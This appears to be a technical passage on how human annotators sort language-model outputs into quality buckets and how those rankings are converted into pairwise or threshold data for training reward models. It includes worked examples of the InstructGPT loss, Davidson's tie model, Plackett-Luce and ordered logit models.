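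Annotators in the two successful pairs had learned to agree with their partner, but not with the other pair. One pair judged information content by how specific a reply was, while the other judged it by how many sentences the reply had and whether it was correct. The two pairs' guidelines for appropriateness were much closer, and so were their appropriateness ratings.

Crowd workers who then used the fourth pair's guidelines reached a kappa of 0.54 on information content, the best result of any group. But their agreement with workers who used the third, fifth and sixth pairs' guidelines was only 0.20, 0.17 and 0.15. People could follow the fourth pair's instructions consistently, but those following other reasonable instructions for the same quality gave quite different ratings.

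The labels "good", "acceptable" and "bad" are at least as vague as "information content", so two projects could each report high agreement while using the labels to mean different things. Publishing the bucket definitions with the data would help, as would asking a few people who haven't seen the definitions to sort a sample of the outputs.

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, gives the example of annotators who consistently prefer longer answers even though length has nothing to do with correctness. Such annotators would agree well under any of the methods. Outputs of known quality, such as a long answer with a serious factual error, are a better test if annotators don't know which outputs they are. If most annotators put that answer in the "good" bucket, their agreement is not evidence that their judgments are right.

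Low agreement isn't always a fault. The review argues that disagreement on matters of taste or culture can reflect real differences between people, and a project may want to keep it in the data. But when annotators disagree about an error that someone can check, such as dangerous advice about medication, the project should send the answer to an expert. If one annotator out of five puts an answer in the "bad" bucket because it recommends a harmful combination of drugs, a majority vote would discard the most important judgement in the set.

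## Turning buckets into model scores and training data

Most training methods need either pairs with a winner and a loser or a number for each output, so they can't use buckets directly. Every way of converting a bucket ranking into one of these forms loses some of what the annotator recorded.

### Eleven pairs from one prompt

Statisticians call the usual conversion rank breaking. It replaces a ranking with a list of pairwise comparisons and treats them as if annotators had made each one separately. For A,D|B,E,F|C, the list has 11 pairs, in which the outputs have these records:

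| Output | Wins | Losses | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D (each) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B, E, F (each) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |

C appears in 5 of the 11 pairs, although the annotator placed it only once. If the annotator misread C and it was the best answer, that one mistake makes all five pairs wrong. An analyst who treats the 11 pairs as independent will therefore report margins of error that are too small.

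An analyst can avoid this by resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs when calculating the margin of error. A more drastic solution is to keep only pairs that share no output, which *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) calls independence-preserving breaking. Six outputs then give at most three pairs, such as A over B, D over E and F over C, and the analyst discards the other eight.

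### The InstructGPT loss

Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT reward model on rankings broken into pairs. For a prompt with K outputs, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum of ln σ(r_winner − r_loser)

Here r is the reward model's score for an output, and the number of pairs is K(K − 1)/2. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the winner's score minus the loser's score into the Bradley-Terry probability that the winner is preferred.

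Suppose the model gives A and D a score of 2, B, E and F a score of 1, and C a score of −1. The six pairs with a difference of 1 each add 0.31 to the sum, the three with a difference of 2 each add 0.13, and the two with a difference of 3 each add 0.05. The total is 2.36, or 0.21 per ordered pair.

Shuffling the pairs made the model overfit partly because the same texts appear in many pairs. In a ranking of nine outputs, each output belongs to eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled data can update the model eight times on the same text. When all the pairs from a prompt are kept in one batch element, they contribute to a single update. This also takes less compute, because the model scores each output only once.

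The labellers could mark ties, but the training didn't use them. An appendix says only, "Ties were dropped." The published formula still divides by all K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain whether the divisor shrinks when some pairs are ties. If it stays at 15 for the six outputs, the loss in the example is 0.16 instead of 0.21, and prompts with many ties have less influence on the model.

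Dropping ties loses much less information when a prompt's outputs are spread over several buckets than when most of them share one. B, E and F each lose to A and D and beat C, so the scores that best fit the 11 pairs are equal for all three, even though no pair compares them with each other. But if all six outputs are in the acceptable bucket, they produce no pairs, so the reward model can't learn from them that they were about equally good.

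The bucket names also disappear, and the scores have no natural zero. After training, OpenAI's team shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstration answers averaged 0.

The method works reasonably well despite these losses. In a test with five groups of labellers, reward models predicted the preferences of the group left out of training 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups in the training data. But Ouyang and colleagues didn't report a version that kept the ties, so we don't know how much dropping them affected accuracy.

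### Giving ties a probability

Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1970 to give ties their own probability. For two outputs with strengths s_i and s_j,

P(i wins) = s_i / (s_i + s_j + v√(s_i s_j))

P(tie) = v√(s_i s_j) / (s_i + s_j + v√(s_i s_j))

The number v measures how readily annotators call a tie. With strengths of 2 and 1 and v = 1, the stronger output wins with probability 0.45, ties with probability 0.32 and loses with probability 0.23. With strengths of 100 and 1 and the same v, the probability of a tie falls to 0.09. Setting v to 0 rules out ties and reduces the model to Bradley-Terry.

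In the first example, the stronger output still wins twice as often as it loses when ties are excluded. Dropping ties therefore doesn't bias the estimated strengths if Davidson's model is right, although it wastes data. Counting each tie as half a win in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model does bias them. The stronger output would get 61% of the credit, which corresponds to a strength ratio of 1.6 instead of 2, so the order is still right but the gap is underestimated.

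Davidson's model suits ties where the rater sees no difference between two outputs. It fits a bucket ranking less well, because it treats every pair as a separate judgement. In a bucket ranking, if B ties with E and E ties with F, B must tie with F, but the model allows any result between B and F.

### Physicians who answered "about equal"

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used Davidson's model in a study with many ties. In June 2026, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 medical questions. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. The physicians rated each pair on a five-point scale, from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better", and did not grade answers individually.

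The main analysis subtracted each system's share of losses from its share of wins. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Feng and colleagues used Davidson's model only as an exploratory check, because it makes stronger assumptions. Davidson's model also ranked OpenEvidence first on all five qualities the physicians judged.

The published win rates allow a rough test of the assumption that v is the same for every pair of systems. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%, with 40.3% ties. These shares give a v of 1.57. Between Gemini and Claude, the shares were 28.5% and 26.4%, with 45.1% ties, which give a v of 1.64. The two values are close even though the first contest was lopsided and the second nearly even. This gives the model some support, but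 it covers only two of the six pairs of systems.

The result for OpenEvidence itself needs more caution because the company ran the survey and paid the physicians, and the questions came from its own users. However, the researchers have no affiliation with the company and did the statistical analysis without knowing which system was which. On questions from an independent benchmark, OpenEvidence's accuracy lead fell to 14.1 points.

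### Ties and the number of comparisons

With ties this common, a ranking of systems needs more data. Suppose one model wins 60% of the comparisons that have a winner. Without ties, its lead reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a difference as real, after about 100 comparisons. If half the comparisons are ties, it takes about 200, and if 88% are ties, about 830.

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, saw this slowdown in experments with the Bradley-Terry model, counting each tie as half a win. When they compared systems that detect toxic comments and rounded each system's confidence to yes or no, 88% of comparisons were ties. They concluded that rankings with so many ties need many comparisons to stabilize. On a movie review task, where about two thirds of comparisons were ties, the ranking stayed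 stable.

They also added artificial ties to a comparison of text-generation models. When half the comparisons were ties, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.8 with one based on average scores. The winner of each pair was the output that an automatic measure put closer to the correct answer, so no person judged any of them. The results therefore show how ties affect the calculated ranking, but not how often people would call a tie.

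Slow convergence is a poor reason to forbid ties. In the 60% example with half the comparisons tied, replacing the ties with coin tosses would raise the number of comparisons needed from about 200 to about 400, because the coin tosses add noise. Forbidding ties reduces that number only if annotators who have to choose find real differences, as they seem to have done with the similar news summaries in the best-worst scaling study.

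### Orders hidden inside a bucket

Outputs may also share a bucket because nobody asked which was better. In that case a model can treat their order as unknown rather than treat them as equal. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings, allows this. It assumes that the annotator picks each output as best with a probability proportional to its strength, then picks the next best from the rest in the same way, and so on.

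Suppose A and D each have a strength of 4; B, E and F each have a strength of 2; and C has a strength of 1. The strengths add up to 15, so A comes first with probability 4/15. The remaining strengths add up to 11, so D comes second with probability 4/11. Continuing to the end gives the order A, D, E, B, F, C a probability of 0.74%. The other 11 strict rankings compatible with A,D|B,E,F|C have the same probability here, so the bucket ranking has a probability of 8.9%. Training adjusts the strengths to raise this probability, without favouring any order inside the buckets.

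The number of possible orders grows quickly as buckets get larger. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, reduce the work by splitting the ranking into comparisons between groups. In this example, the group A and D beats all the others, and then the group B, E and F beats C. The first comparison has 2 possible orders in its winning group and the second has 6, so the computer adds up 8 terms instead of 12. An analyst with plenty of data can use even simpler comparisons, although each ranking then contributes less information.

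Their method is for large collections, and a project with nine outputs per prompt has little need for it. Even if eight outputs share one bucket above a single worse one, there are only 40,320 possible orders, and an equivalent formula that uses subsets instead of orders has 256 terms.

### When broken rankings mislead

Rank breaking is simpler, but it can give the wrong strengths no matter how much data a project collects. Suppose X has a strength of 2, Y and Z each have a strength of 1, and annotators pick only the worst of the three, which puts two outputs in the upper bucket and one in the lower. X would beat Y in a direct comparison with odds of 2 to 1.

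Under the Plackett-Luce model, X is the worst in 2 of every 12 answers, and Y and Z in 5 each. Rank breaking records that X beat Y when Y is the worst, that Y beat X when X is the worst, and nothing about X and Y when Z is the worst. X therefore beats Y in 5 of every 7 recorded pairs, or odds of 2.5 to 1. This overstates X's advantage because it leaves out the answers where Z is the worst, in which X would have come above Y only 60% of the time.

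Asking annotators for the best output instead avoids this error. They would pick X in 6 of every 12 answers and Y in 3, which gives the correct odds of 2 to 1. The difference arises because the model builds a ranking from the top down.

Hossein Azari Soufiani and co-authors worked out which pairs are safe to use under this model. In *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), Khetan and Oh explain the rule in terms of "separators", which are outputs that share their place with no other output and have at least one output below them. The safe pairs are those between a separator and the outputs below it, as long as all pairs from the same separator have equal weight.

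In a strict ranking, every output except the last is a separator, so all the pairs are safe. In the best-worst answer A|B,D|C, only A is a separator, so A's three wins are safe but B's and D's wins over C are not. A,D|B,E,F|C has no separator, because A and D share a bucket, B, E and F share another, and C has nothing below it. Khetan and Oh use an example with this shape, two items above three above one, in their paper on tradeoffs and note that none of its pairs are safe.

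This bias is probably less serious for bucket ranking than it sounds. The proof assumes that tied outputs have a hidden order, but if the annotator really saw no difference, Davidson's model may be a better description, and it allows dropping the ties. The theory also assumes that the project fixes the size of each bucket in advance. Annotators who use named buckets choose the sizes themselves, a case that Khetan and Oh leave for future research. In the X, Y and Z example, the bias exaggerates a gap but doesn't change the order. With little data, a biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one, because it uses more pairs and its estimates vary less. It is an open question whether the bias noticeably harms a reward model.

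For strict rankings, the remaining disagreement is about statistical efficiency. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that InstructGPT's method of splitting rankings into pairs is unbiased but gives more variable estimates than fitting the whole ranking at once. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) finds that simple rank breaking, which also splits rankings into pairs, performs about as well as the full method in its setting.

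Better weights can close some of the accuracy gap between rank breaking and the full model. The data-driven weights divide each output's wins by the number of outputs ranked below it, so the best of six outputs contributes five pairs, each with a weight of one fifth. In a simulation where annotators ranked only their top choices, these weights made rank breaking as accurate as the full model.

### Cut points on a quality scale

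None of these methods uses the names of the buckets. A threshold model does, by assuming that each output has a quality score and that cut points divide the scale into buckets. With three buckets and cut points at −1 and 1, the most common version, the ordered logit model, gives

P(bad) = σ(−1 − score)

P(bad or acceptable) = σ(1 − score)

The chance of "acceptable" is the difference between the two. For three example scores, the model predicts:

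| Score | Bad | Acceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 2 | 5% | 22% | 73% |

Training estimates the scores and the cut points together. A project can also give each annotator separate cut points, so that an annotator's strictness doesn't lower the estimated scores. For example, if a strict annotator's cut points are 0 and 2, that annotator has only a 50% chance of rating an output with a score of 2 as "good". Separate cut points would suit the two annotators who agreed on the order of A to F but drew the boundaries in different places.

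Rank breaking can't use a prompt whose six outputs are all bad, but a threshold model can learn from it. The threshold model ignores any order inside the buckets, though a project could add an ordinary pairwise loss for pairs in the same bucket.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference provides the best evidence on how much the data format matters. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate single responses and also grade the difference between two responses. They trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks and measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score.

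| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with a required margin for stronger ones | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the penalty for a pair by 1 if the winner was slightly better, 2 if it was better and 3 if it was much better. With these weights, preferences did about as well as ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded.

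Using both ratings and preferences gave the best result, raising the score from 93.0 to 93.7. Exaggerating the changes from the second round of training then raised it to 94.1. The first gain is equivalent to about 20 tasks, so it is modest evidence that ratings and preferences complement each other. It is still encouraging for named buckets with ranking inside them, which provide both.

Buckets also give a rough measure of how strongly one output is preferred to another. In the A-to-F example, A and D are two buckets above C, so the pairs A-C and D-C could have a weight of 2 and the other nine pairs a weight of 1. This is only an analogy with the weighted preferences, since Wang and colleagues did not test buckets.

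In one of their early experiments, they turned ratings of single responses into preferences, and the resulting reward models were comparatively poor. They suspect that people have different expectations when they rate one response at a time. Pairs from buckets may avoid this problem because the annotator sees the outputs together.

### Learning the size of a preference

The weights of 1, 2 and 3 are arbitrary, and so are the required margins. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a threshold model of the difference between two responses' scores. The model's cut points separate "slightly better" from "better", with a middle level for ties. The method does not sort single outputs into buckets.

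They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two HelpSteer datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, which makes 12 combinations. Their best version, which uses the same cut points in both directions, had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12. Averaged over all 12, it beat the three earlier methods by 1.8 to 4.3 points. The gain is useful but not uniform. On RewardBench, for example, one of the earlier methods scored almost 4 points higher when both were used to train the Zephyr model on HelpSteer2.

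The main result was a large drop in the severity of mistakes. Compared with a plain Bradley-Terry model, the new method reduced the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282, and the average score gap in the wrong direction from 3.83 to 0.50. The change in the gap is hard to interpret because reward scores have no fixed unit, and the new method's penalty for large cut points probably shrinks the scores too. Comparing the wrong gaps with the typical gap in correct cases would be fairer.

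The test with shifted labels is more relevant to buckets. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted 25% to 100% of the labels by one level to imitate annotators who use the scale differently. The average RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. If the same holds for single outputs, a threshold model could still work when annotators are consistently strict about "good".

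Projects without grades can try to infer how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses clues such as how quickly the annotator chose, since faster choices often mean stronger preferences. Knowing the strength helps predict comparisons that nobody made. For example, someone who strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B probably prefers B to C. In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. Real response times also depend on the length of the text and the speed of the reader, so the method compares them only within similar groups, such as choices by the same annotator. Buckets show preference strength more directly, but more coarsely.

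### Which data for which use

Pairwise comparisons are enough to show which system people prefer, but they can miss more important differences in how often the systems produce bad outputs. Suppose model X's outputs are 60% good, 20% acceptable and 20% bad, while model Y's are 30% good, 70% acceptable and never bad. If quality varies independently between the models, X wins 42% of comparisons and Y wins 26%, with 32% ties. A developer of a story-writing tool might reasonably choose X, but a hospital would want Y. Named buckets or ratings would show both which model people prefer and how often each model's outputs are bad.

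For reward models that guide further training, the order of the outputs for each prompt matters most, and pairs capture it well. Wang and colleagues recommend Bradley-Terry models because they were the most accurate, slightly ahead of models trained on ratings. Ranking inside the buckets is most useful here, especially when the outputs come from one model and mostly fall in the same bucket. Also keeping the bucket labels takes almost no extra effort and lets the developer try weighted pairs or a threshold model later.

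Filtering out unacceptable outputs requires an absolute standard, which Bradley-Terry scores don't provide. On RewardBench, the scores from Wang and colleagues' best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with those of other responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues prefer models trained on ratings for filtering, because a predicted rating of 3 on their 0-to-4 scale means "mostly helpful" for any prompt.

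Named buckets can serve the same purpose. With a threshold model, a developer could discard every output with more than a 5% chance of being bad, and set a lower limit for medical advice. Those probabilities are only as reliable as the way annotators use the label "bad", so the developer should have people check a sample of the outputs that pass.
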